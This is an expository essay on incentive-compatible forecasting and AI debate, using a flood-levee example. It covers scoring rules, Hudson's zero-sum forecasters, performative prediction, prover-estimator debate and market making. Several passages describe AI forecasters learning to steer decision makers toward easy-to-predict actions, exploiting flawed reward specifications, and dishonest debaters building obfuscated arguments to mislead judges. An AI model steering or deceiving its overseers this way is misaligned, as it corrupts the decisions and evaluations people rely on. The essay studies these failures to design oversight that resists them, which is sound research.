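Making the bad plan less likely to be chosen reduces the expected harm per decision but raises the possible payments without limit. Chen and colleagues show how to fit the lottery to a budget. If the largest payment before scaling is $1,000 and the authority has $20,000, every plan needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. The authority can give the remaining probability to its favourite plan.

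They also prove that the random choice is unavoidable if every forecast must have a strict incentive for honesty. If two experts disagree only about a plan that the authority will never choose, any given report would earn either of them the same amount on average, because only the plans they agree about can affect their pay. No payment rule can then make each expert strictly prefer its own honest report.

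As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it is not credible that a manager would hire the worse developer because of a lottery. A public body would have even more trouble explaining to residents why it chose the more dangerous plan by lottery. If the debaters expect it to ignore a draw that is hard to justify, they again have an incentive to steer its decision with their forecasts.

A lottery also removes common causes, such as the state of the authority's budget. If many districts hold lotteries and those with sound levees give the new plan better odds, a simple comparison of flood rates would still be misleading. Dividing each result by that district's odds also corrects for this.

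The authority could reasonably use lotteries for small decisions, such as how often to inspect individual sections where a mistake means an early repair.

### Paying for good results

Othman and Sandholm's proof covers only rules that ignore what the decision maker wants. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study rules that take this into account. The expert recommends an action, the decision maker takes it, and the expert's pay rises in proportion to how good the outcome is for the decision maker. In the simplest version, a consultant gets a fixed share in the company they advise.

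The pay can also reveal how good the expert expects the result to be. Let y be 1 if there is no serious flood and 0 if there is one, and let m be the expert's stated chance of no flood under the plan it recommends. One of their rules then becomes

m·y − m²/2 = ½y − ½(y − m)²

The right-hand side is half a point for avoiding a flood, minus half the Brier score. An expert who honestly reports m expects a score of m²/2, which is 0.378 for the old plan, 0.353 for the new one and almost nothing for giving up the levee. The bonus for avoiding a flood outweighs the better Brier score the expert could get by recommending a plan that makes a flood predictable, so the expert does best by recommending the safest plan and reporting its real risk.

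Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the outcome, its expected value to the decision maker. This is enough if all that matters is whether a flood happens. But if damage matters too, an expert could report a sure loss of 100 homes as a 10% chance of losing 1,000 without changing its expected score. Rewarding the expert for getting such details right would again make it favour plans whose details are easy to predict.

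The authority also has to say exactly what it values, including how much risk it would accept for a given saving in dollars. An AI expert can exploit any mistake in that statement. For example, if the authority rewards years without a *recorded* flood, a plan that weakens record-keeping looks attractive. Hudson adds that the method can fail when an outcome changes what the decision maker wants or prevents them from reporting honestly.

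This approach fits badly with debate. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several experts, none should be able to sell shares in the project short, which would let them profit if it goes badly. Under the difference payment, A pays B if a flood comes, and B pays A if it doesn't, so B holds a short position.

### Forecasting a test instead of the flood

The authority doesn't need a lottery if it asks for forecasts of something it will observe whichever plan it chooses, because its choice then can't change anyone's pay. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call the thing being forecast a proxy in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. For example, the authority could commission a test of the clay and keep the result sealed until the debaters have forecast it. It then opens the result, pays the debaters, and adopts the plan that looks best.

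In the simulations by Wang and Pfeiffer, an action that will succeed gives a positive signal two times in three, and one that will fail gives a positive signal one time in three. If the chance of success is g, the chance of a positive signal is

q = ⅔g + ⅓(1 − g) = (1 + g)/3

The authority can solve this for g, which gives g = 3q − 1. If the debaters give the test a 62% chance of a positive result, their forecast implies that the plan has an 86% chance of success. Simulated agents using this method learned to make decisions that were about as good as those of a statistical model that had all their information.

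A weak test also gives debaters less incentive to forecast accurately. Whether the chance of success is 84% or 87% changes the chance of a positive signal by only one percentage point. A debater who confuses the two worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0001, compared with 0.0009 if the authority could score forecasts of the flood directly. Any error in the debaters' forecasts of the test also triples when the authority converts those forecasts into a flood risk.

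The bigger difficulty is finding the formula. The simulated decision maker learned how to use the signal by watching the outcomes of many decisions. The authority would have to know how often clay that passes the test gives way over the next twenty years, which is much of what A and B disagree about. Wang and Pfeiffer also assume that the forecasters' information and the decision maker's signal are independent once the outcome is known, so the method would fail if a debater had seen the survey behind the sealed test.

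They suggest that a decision maker with no signal of its own get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or from two outside experts who score each other. Only the adviser's pay depends on the eventual outcome, but having the experts score each other brings back the risk that they collude or make the same mistake.

### Two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal resembles debate more than the other repairs do. Two or more forecasters each give a probability for every outcome under every action. After the decision maker acts and sees the result, each forecaster receives its score minus the others' average score. With two forecasters and the Brier score, this is the difference payment a designer could use for A and B on inspection forecasts. Hudson shows that this payment can also stop the forecasters from steering the decision.

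If the authority chooses a more predictable plan, both forecasters' scores improve by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A reply under the forum post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* points out that making the river less predictable doesn't help a forecaster either, because it hurts both scores equally.

The proof needs a rule for what the authority does when the forecasts differ, and Hudson's main version uses an optimistic one. For each plan, the authority takes the lowest flood risk that either forecaster reports, and it adopts the plan with the smallest of these numbers. Hudson also assumes that both forecasters know the true chances, which are again 13% for the old plan and 16% for the new one.

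Either forecaster can guarantee itself a payment of zero by copying the other. Since the payments always add up to zero, neither can expect more than zero in equilibrium. The rest of the proof shows that any lie that affects the decision would let the other forecaster earn more.

Suppose A tries to get the new plan adopted by claiming that its risk is only 5%. Under the optimistic rule, A's claim gets the plan adopted whatever B says. B can therefore report the true 16% without changing the decision, and expects to gain (0.05 − 0.16)² = 0.0121 at A's expense. So in equilibrium nobody claims a risk below 13%, the true risk of the best plan.

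Now suppose A makes the old plan look bad by reporting 25% for it. B can report the true 13%. Since no forecast is lower, the authority keeps the old plan, and B expects to gain (0.25 − 0.13)² = 0.0144. The only stable forecasts for the old plan are therefore the honest ones, and the authority always chooses that plan.

Hudson proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones make this work. Some other decision rules also work. For example, with two forecasters, the authority can average their forecasts instead of using the more optimistic one, provided its preferences meet a standard condition of expected-utility theory.

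#### What they can still say about the rejected plan

If the authority keeps the old plan, nobody scores the forecasts for the new one, so the forecasters lose nothing by getting them somewhat wrong. This leaves them with only a weak incentive to be honest, even though they gain nothing by lying.

There is a limit to how wrong the forecasters can be. If A said 60% for the new plan, B could claim 12.9%. The authority would adopt the plan, and B's forecast would be off by about three percentage points while A's would be off by 44. To be safe from this, each forecaster must stay within about three points of the truth, between 13% and 19%.

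The limit is much looser for terrible plans. To exploit a false forecast about giving up the levee, B would have to claim a risk below 13% when the true risk is 97%. B's error would be at least 84 points, so any forecast from 13% to 100% could stand. The authority would know that it had chosen the best plan, but not how much worse the alternatives were.

Hudson proposes that the authority adopt any plan the forecasters disagree about, which makes honesty strictly best for every plan. But real forecasters always disagree a little, so the authority would end up choosing almost at random. In a more practical version, the authority holds a lottery among only the plans it would be willing to risk if it knew the truth. This makes honesty strictly best for those plans without giving a disastrous plan any chance of being chosen.

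#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker favoured the actions with better forecasts, and the training method let the forecaster learn how its forecasts affected the choice.

A model trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate on the action the decision maker chose. After early progress, its accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The model had learned to steer the decision maker towards actions that were easy to forecast. With the zero-sum score, accuracy rose throughout training, both on the chosen action and across all eight, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

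Hudson then took models that had already learned to steer and tried to remove that behavior. A zero-sum contest between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed it faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering did. The results held when Hudson changed the decision rule, used the Brier score or added forecasters. But the world was tiny and the forecasters exchanged no arguments, so the experiment is evidence about the scoring rule and not about debate.

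#### When the forecasters disagree

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both forecasters know the truth. But A and B are debating because they disagree, and each expects to gain from the other's mistake.

Suppose A and B both put the old plan's risk at 12%, but A believes the new plan's risk is 5% and B believes it is 20%. The authority averages their forecasts. If both report honestly, the average for the new plan is 12.5%, so the authority keeps the old plan. Neither earns anything, because they gave the same forecast for the old plan.

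B can do better by reporting 18% for the new plan. The average falls to 11.5%, the authority adopts the plan, and B expects to gain

(0.05 − 0.20)² − (0.18 − 0.20)² = 0.0221

B has helped get a plan adopted that B believes is eight percentage points more dangerous, because B can gain from A's mistake only if that plan is adopted. Under the optimistic rule, B wouldn't even need to lie, since A's 5% forecast would be enough by itself.

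The optimistic rule also goes wrong when forecasters make honest errors. If ten plans each carry a 15% risk, and two forecasters assess every plan with errors of typically five points, the lowest of the twenty forecasts will average about 6%. The authority loses nothing by its choice, because the plans are equally good, but it will badly underestimate the risk it has taken.

Hudson considers differences in the forecasters' information the main gap in the theory, but finds them less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. In the experiment, Hudson made the forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of one network, which is a milder difference than a lasting disagreement about how clay ages.

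Debaters also have an interest in the decision if the designer rewards A for getting the plan approved. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who receives a kickback if the mayor expects rain and moves a ceremony into a relative's banquet hall. Boutilier's solution is to pay the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. That gain is hard to know with people. In debate, the designer sets the reward for winning and can easily subtract it, but this cancels the reward. The designer would then have to reward only the forecasts and find another reason for A and B to argue well.

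### Forecasts that change the flood itself

A published forecast can affect the flood directly, as well as through the authority's choice of plan. For example, if a high forecast drives away the businesses whose taxes pay for levee repairs, the levee gets weaker. Researchers call a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts a performative prediction.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a case where the real chance moves towards the forecast. If the chance starts at p and the forecaster reports r, it becomes

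αr + (1 − α)p

where α measures how strongly the forecast influences events. Under the Brier score, and with α below ½, the best report is

p − α(1 − 2p)/(2 − 4α)

unless this is below 0 or above 1, in which case the nearest limit is best. Suppose the chance of a flood is 20% and α is a quarter. The forecaster could honestly say 20%, and the chance would stay at 20%. But the best report is 5%, which lowers the real chance only to about 16%. The forecaster gains because a less likely flood is easier to predict, and this more than makes up for being 11 points wrong. The lower risk is welcome, but the authority would plan for a much safer river than it has.

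If the starting chance is above 50%, the same incentive pushes the forecast and the real chance upwards. In another of Chan's models, confident forecasts make people careless or complacent, so the real chance moves towards 50%. The forecaster then avoids sounding confident and reports too high a number for unlikely events. Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper score makes honest forecasting the best strategy, except when the chance starts at 0%, 50% or 100%.

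Chan's proposed fix is to pay forecasters a fixed salary and penalise them if an audit finds that they misreported. An investigator can subpoena a bank's documents to learn what its analysts believed, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm this way. The auditor would also need a way to recognise the honest forecast.

The problem extends beyond these two models. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let the outcome depend on the forecast in almost any smooth way. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it, and prove that under mild conditions the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best-scoring report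 and the real probabilities was 0.10, about the result of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

With only two outcomes, a designer can choose a proper score that makes the error as small as desired, but the score has to punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For an error of at most 0.01 when the event's probability can shift as much as the forecast does, the formula for such a score punishes a small mistake near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as one near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as no damage, some damage and severe damage, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

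A fixed point isn't necessarily a good result either. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for 60%. The score therefore favours 10% and 90% over 60%, but it is the same whether the bank is probably safe or will probably fail.

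A designer can remove the reward for influencing events by training the forecaster on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts and treating those outcomes as fixed. In the flood example, when the forecaster starts at 5%, floods happen about 16% of the time, so it moves to 16%. Floods then happen 19% of the time, and the forecast soon settles at the honest 20%. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Both end up honest, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank survives.

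Even so, a system trained only on past events may learn to influence new ones. Hudson points out that this could happen if the system searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers keep whichever models have scored best.

Forecasting each plan's outcome separately removes part of the problem, because it holds the authority's response fixed. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove more generally that if a forecast is conditional on everything through which it could influence the outcome, there is a correct answer that the forecast can't change. They also prove that ordinary proper scores can still fail to reward that answer, for the same reason as in Othman and Sandholm's example.

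The plans must therefore be detailed. If the new plan leaves the inspection dates open, a forecast of 20% could frighten crews into inspecting more often, and the forecast would again affect the flood. Filling in the details can turn two plans into a thousand. Hudson shows that the authority can still find the best one with about ten comparisons, by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking the forecasters which half to keep. The authority should also keep the numbers from the public until it has ruled, although it can't hide them for twenty years.

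### The outcome still has to arrive

All of these repairs except the audit depend on someone eventually observing what happened under the plan the authority chose. The audit needs someone who can recognise the honest answer. The lottery, the bonus for avoiding a flood and Hudson's zero-sum score all reward forecasters according to that outcome. Proxy forecasting can reward them earlier, but the authority still needs past outcomes to learn what the proxy indicates.

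Payment for the twenty-year flood forecasts would come in 2046, with the problems of a late reward. The fixes are more useful for results that arrive soon after the ruling. The authority could ask A and B how much water will seep through the levee in the first season under each plan, and pay them the difference in their scores for the plan it adopts. Over many such rulings, it could check whether a debater's forecasts are less accurate when they determine which plan is adopted than when they don't.

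## Having debaters argue over the probabilities

When the outcome won't be known in time, A and B can still argue about the probabilities. A divides the forecast of 5% into smaller claims, B disputes some of them, and they continue until they reach a claim the authority can rule on. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always compute which half of the count was wrong, but a wrong probability may come from an error spread so thinly across the smaller claims that neither debater can point to it.

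### Arguments that hide their flaw

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems that were too hard for the judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

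A judge might learn to distrust that argument, because finding factors is known to be much harder than testing whether they exist. The physics arguments were harder to recognise as suspect. To defend an answer, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends both statements in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, two rounds leave four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

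A could do something similar with the levee by dividing it into 400 short sections and giving each a 0.013% chance of causing a serious flood within twenty years. If the sections fail independently, the total chance is about 5%. B's 20% is equivalent to about 0.056% per section. B can't name a weak section because B thinks the clay is slightly worse everywhere. Whichever section the authority examines, both debaters will agree that it is almost certain to hold.

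The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones. Almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct, so a few checks won't distinguish it from an honest one, in which every step is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaws in it. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that only many flaws together would overturn it.

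They also doubt that debate can supervise knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. An engineer who has worked on hundreds of levees may be right to be 90% confident about this one, yet be unable to give reasons that the authority could check one by one.

### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol from 2025 changes which debater has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability of each. The prover must then show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

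The protocol needs a yes-or-no question, so suppose A claims that the flood risk under the new plan is below 10%. The debate then runs as follows:

1. B states the probability that A's claim is true.
2. A says whether B's number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If B thinks that two of them can't both be true, B can say so without knowing which is false.
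4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from B's probabilities and works out whether the larger claim would be true if those answers were right.
5. A picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. When they reach the last subclaim, the judge rules on it.

Let p be B's probability for a claim, and let v be 1 if the claim comes out true in step 4 and 0 if it comes out false. A earns

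s × (v − p)

where s is 1 if A called B's number too low, −1 if A called it too high, and 0 if A called it about right. B loses whatever A earns. On average, A profits only if B's probabilities for the subclaims contradict B's earlier number in the direction A predicted. In the last round, v is the judge's verdict. A also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more B's first number agrees with A's answer.

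This gives debaters little reward for obfuscated arguments. Suppose A splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. B gives each a 25% chance of being false. A must pick one to pursue and will probably pick a true one, where B's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If A splits that subclaim into four and picks again, B will be off by only about 6 points. A can't reliably predict the direction of any larger error, so A gains very little.

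### Why the argument has to be stable

The same rule lets B attack honest arguments by slightly doubting every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

Suppose A offers five lines of evidence that the risk is below 10%: clay tests, seepage readings, the levee's behaviour in past storms, a computer model and the records of similar levees. A's claim stands if at least three of the five hold up, and all five do, so it would take three errors to overturn it. If each line has an ε chance of error, the chance of three or more errors is at most 5ε/3, so ρ is 5/3. If the claim needed all five to hold, one error would overturn it, and ρ would be 5.

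Now suppose B dishonestly gives A's true claim only a 40% chance. To stay consistent, B also has to understate the subclaims:

| A's claim is true if | ρ | How far B must understate each subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five lines of evidence hold | 5/3 | 36 percentage points |
| All five lines of evidence hold | 5 | 12 percentage points |
| All 100 steps of a long argument hold | 100 | 0.6 percentage points |

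In the first case, A can pick a subclaim on which B's probability is 36 points too low and let the judge confirm it. In the last case, B's errors are all small.

The protocol makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so that B can't gain from an early lie by telling the truth later. With one split and a ρ of 5/3, the starting reward has a weight of 0.36, the consistency check 0.6 and the judge's ruling 1. By saying 40% instead of 100%, B gains 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216 at the start, but it loses more than that later. If B then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, it loses 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the contradiction. If B stays consistent with the lie, it loses 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 at the judge's ruling.

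Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results. The first, completeness, concerns an honest prover who knows the right answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument. If the prover splits claims d times, its expected reward is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. The second, soundness, holds even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below

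(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be as small as the designer likes. A prover that lies more often therefore earns less. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount grows with 1/η² and very quickly with the number of subclaims per split. Going from five subclaims to ten multiplies the limit in the proof by about 65,000, so A has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

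Stability also determines how long training takes. If A splits a claim into five parts, then splits each part the same way, for six levels in total, the argument has 15,625 final claims. An opponent searching at random for a single flaw would need about that many debates to find it. With a ρ of 5/3, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like (5/3)⁶, or about 21.

Three of the researchers corrected an error in the first version of the main theorem in the July 2026 revision. The revision defines stability using each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong instead of conditional probabilities. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and the paper has no experiments testing whether ordinary training would find a good estimator.

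A levee is a hard case for stability, because one weak section can flood the valley. An argument that all 400 sections will hold has a ρ of 400, so B could defeat it even if A were right. A would do better with evidence that doesn't depend on any single item, such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a majority of scientific studies. Suppose 40 of 60 comparable levees had a low flood risk under similar plans, and A claims only that most did. Ten of the 40 findings would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If someone picked those ten at random, each finding would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. This claim is much more stable than the one about all 400 sections, but it gives the judge less information about this particular levee.

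If A has only an unstable argument for a true conclusion, A still loses. Buhl and colleagues treat this as making the protocol less useful, not less safe, because it gives no answer where it might have given a false one. Their safety case leaves a blank for evidence that real questions are stable enough.

### Where the judge still has to check

The judge rules only once, on the last subclaim. If that subclaim is about the strength of a clay sample, the authority can send the sample to a laboratory, but no test this year can settle a subclaim that the clay will lose less than a tenth of its strength by 2046.

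The theorem covers such a claim only in a limited sense. It defines the right answer as the one supported by an argument whose final steps the human judge would accept, regardless of how the real river behaves. If the authority guesses about the clay, the theorem counts that guess as correct, and A learns to defend forecasts that fit the authority's guesses.

Completeness also requires A to know the answer to every subclaim. Nobody knows whether a flood will come, so A can't use the protocol to prove that none will. A can at most prove that the evidence supports a risk below 10%, and only if the authority can recognise good evidence.

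Stability gives some protection against occasional mistakes. If each of the authority's final rulings has a 5% chance of being wrong and ρ is 5/3, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most about 8% after one split, 14% after two and 23% after three. But if the authority always underestimates how quickly clay weakens, its rulings on the subject may all be wrong in the same direction, and the conclusion can be wrong every time.

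Buhl and colleagues describe another way a debater can get a false conclusion past an honest judge, which is to use a word in different senses in different subclaims. The debater might show that "serious floods" were rare by counting only floods that killed people, and then apply the result to floods that enter a hundred homes. A judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Other debate protocols let an opponent question an earlier copy of the debater about what it meant, but prover-estimator debate doesn't yet allow this.

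Even when the judge can check the last subclaim, the guarantees hold only on average over many debates. They give A a reason to be honest during training, but the authority can't learn from them whether A is right about this plan.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

Another proposal trains a model to predict the judge's beliefs instead of having two opposing sides debate. In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a model called M predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, gives the person an argument meant to move their belief as far as possible from M's prediction. M then predicts again, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. After training, the designer keeps only M.

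Suppose M predicts that the authority will end up giving a serious flood an 8% chance. The adversary points out that the plan halves inspections on the oldest stretch, and the authority moves to 14%. M raises its prediction to 14%, so the adversary can now gain by arguing the other way. The adversary shows that the new inspections use better instruments, and the authority moves down to 11%. If no further argument changes the authority's mind, M settles at 11%.

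The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If the price is 8% and the trader can raise the chance to 14%, the trader can profit by buying before raising it. A stable price suggests no such opportunity remains. In this method the "event" is the judge's belief, so a stable prediction means the adversary can find no argument that would change that belief.

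That belief is the true probability only if hearing more arguments brings the judge closer to the truth. Suppose the authority dismisses every warning about old clay because the levee has never failed. Its belief may then stay at 5% however much it hears. If so, M gets a perfect score for predicting 5%, even if the real chance is 20%. Hubinger acknowledges that a false argument may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every counterargument. He hopes that letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself will expose lies in its arguments, but the authority can make its mistake about clay without anyone lying.

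Training may also never reach the final belief. One commenter asks what M would predict if an educated person in 1690 wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without settling it. If training always stops after a fixed number of arguments, M learns to predict what the person would think at that point, which may depend mostly on their background and temperament. Hubinger replies that he would run the process until it converges, but that he can't say how M would behave on a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

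Other commenters suggest ways the process could go wrong. The adversary might find an argument that makes the judge stop reading, which would freeze the judge's belief wherever that argument left it. The judge may also have to read too much. In an ordinary debate about the sum of a long list, the judge has to check only one small sum, as with the primes. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer without trusting the adversary, which could mean checking every number. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary cite M's predictions about parts of the list. But those predictions could then be circular. M might predict that few inspections are needed because the levee is sound, and that the levee is sound because few inspections have found problems.

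*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) discusses market making for groups of language models, in which the models trade claims until the price reflects their collective belief. The method would then be related to peer prediction and share its risk that the models all agree on a mistake.

### What happened when people argued about distant risks

People have already tried to settle long-range forecasts by argument. A tournament on existential risk, held from June to October 2022, offered money to participants who persuaded others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe of any kind, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.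 The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Some participants later blamed the format. Teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people worked mainly through written comments. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the argument by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The complaints come from a few people who chose to respond, but they suggest the tournament tested slow and often interrupted arguments.

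In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, asking for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees doubted that the effect would be as large for experts or superforecasters. Still, an authority should probably ask its judges for numbers in more than one format before attributing those numbers to the debate.

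In 2023, the same institute tried a smaller, more intensive discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

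| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

This small change wasn't all due to argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

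Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that humans had driven many other large mammals to extinction. A sceptic who can't find the mistake in a long argument may still reasonably think it contains one, and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position.

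The participants were trying to persuade people who already held strong views, whereas a debate is meant to inform a judge who may have none, so the results are only indirect evidence about what the flood authority would do. They also can't show whether either group should have changed its view, because nobody knows the true risk.

### Finding a question that would change someone's mind

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views of the risk by 2100. One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

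One way to value such a question is to ask how much its answer should improve a person's forecast. They give two examples of typical good questions:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Both sets of numbers pass the expected-evidence check. To measure what the answer is worth, let

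H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H(p) is how far below zero a forecaster's log score should fall, on average, if their forecast of p is right. The worried participant starts at H(25%) = 0.562 and can expect an average of 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%) = 0.533 after learning the answer to the question. The question is worth the difference, 0.029, which is about 5% of what they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The same calculation gives about 9% for the sceptic. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5% to 10% by the institute's measure.

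A question can be informative for both sides without bringing their probabilities much closer. The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

The flood debate shows why the reduction can be so small. Suppose A and B consider whether seepage will exceed a certain level next season:

| | A | B | Gap |
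|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of high seepage | 20% | 50% | |
| Flood forecast if seepage is high | 13% | 30% | 17 points |
| Flood forecast if it is not | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Flood forecast now | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

An observer who takes the average of their views gives high seepage a 35% chance, so the expected gap afterward is 0.35 × 17 + 0.65 × 7 = 10.5 points. That would close nearly a third of the disagreement. But suppose both debaters gave high seepage the same chance, c. If A's forecast becomes a₁ or a₀, and B's becomes b₁ or b₀, the expected difference is

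c(b₁ − a₁) + (1 − c)(b₀ − a₀) = b − a

which is exactly the difference they have now. A test question can therefore be expected to bring two people together only if they disagree about its answer. Rosenberg and colleagues found that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100, which left the questions little to work with.

The two groups were much closer on some longer-range forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30%. They mainly disagreed about timing. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

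The authority could ask A and B to look for such questions before it rules. If they disagree about next season's seepage, it could adopt the plan for one year and measure the seepage. If they expect the same readings and disagree only about what happens to the clay after 2040, a short test is unlikely to narrow their disagreement.

### Language models arguing about real forecasts

AI systems can hold such discussions on hundreds of questions whose outcomes researchers already know. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 forecasting questions from Metaculus to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. The researchers scored the median forecast of each group by log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better:

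| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Forecasts by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 4% when the models discussed the questions. Copies of one model didn't improve, perhaps because they tend to make the same mistakes. Even the best result is uncertain, because Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Giving the models more background information didn't make their first forecasts significantly better, so the improvement probably didn't come from sharing facts.

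*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares five ways to organise copies of Claude Opus 4.6, using 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In one, three copies criticised each other's forecasts over two rounds. The researchers expected this to improve calibration but also to suppress minority views, which would make the forecasts worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. No difference between any two methods remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 questions.

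*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports a more favourable result using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini were better calibrated than Metaculus on a set of questions. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, and good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative.

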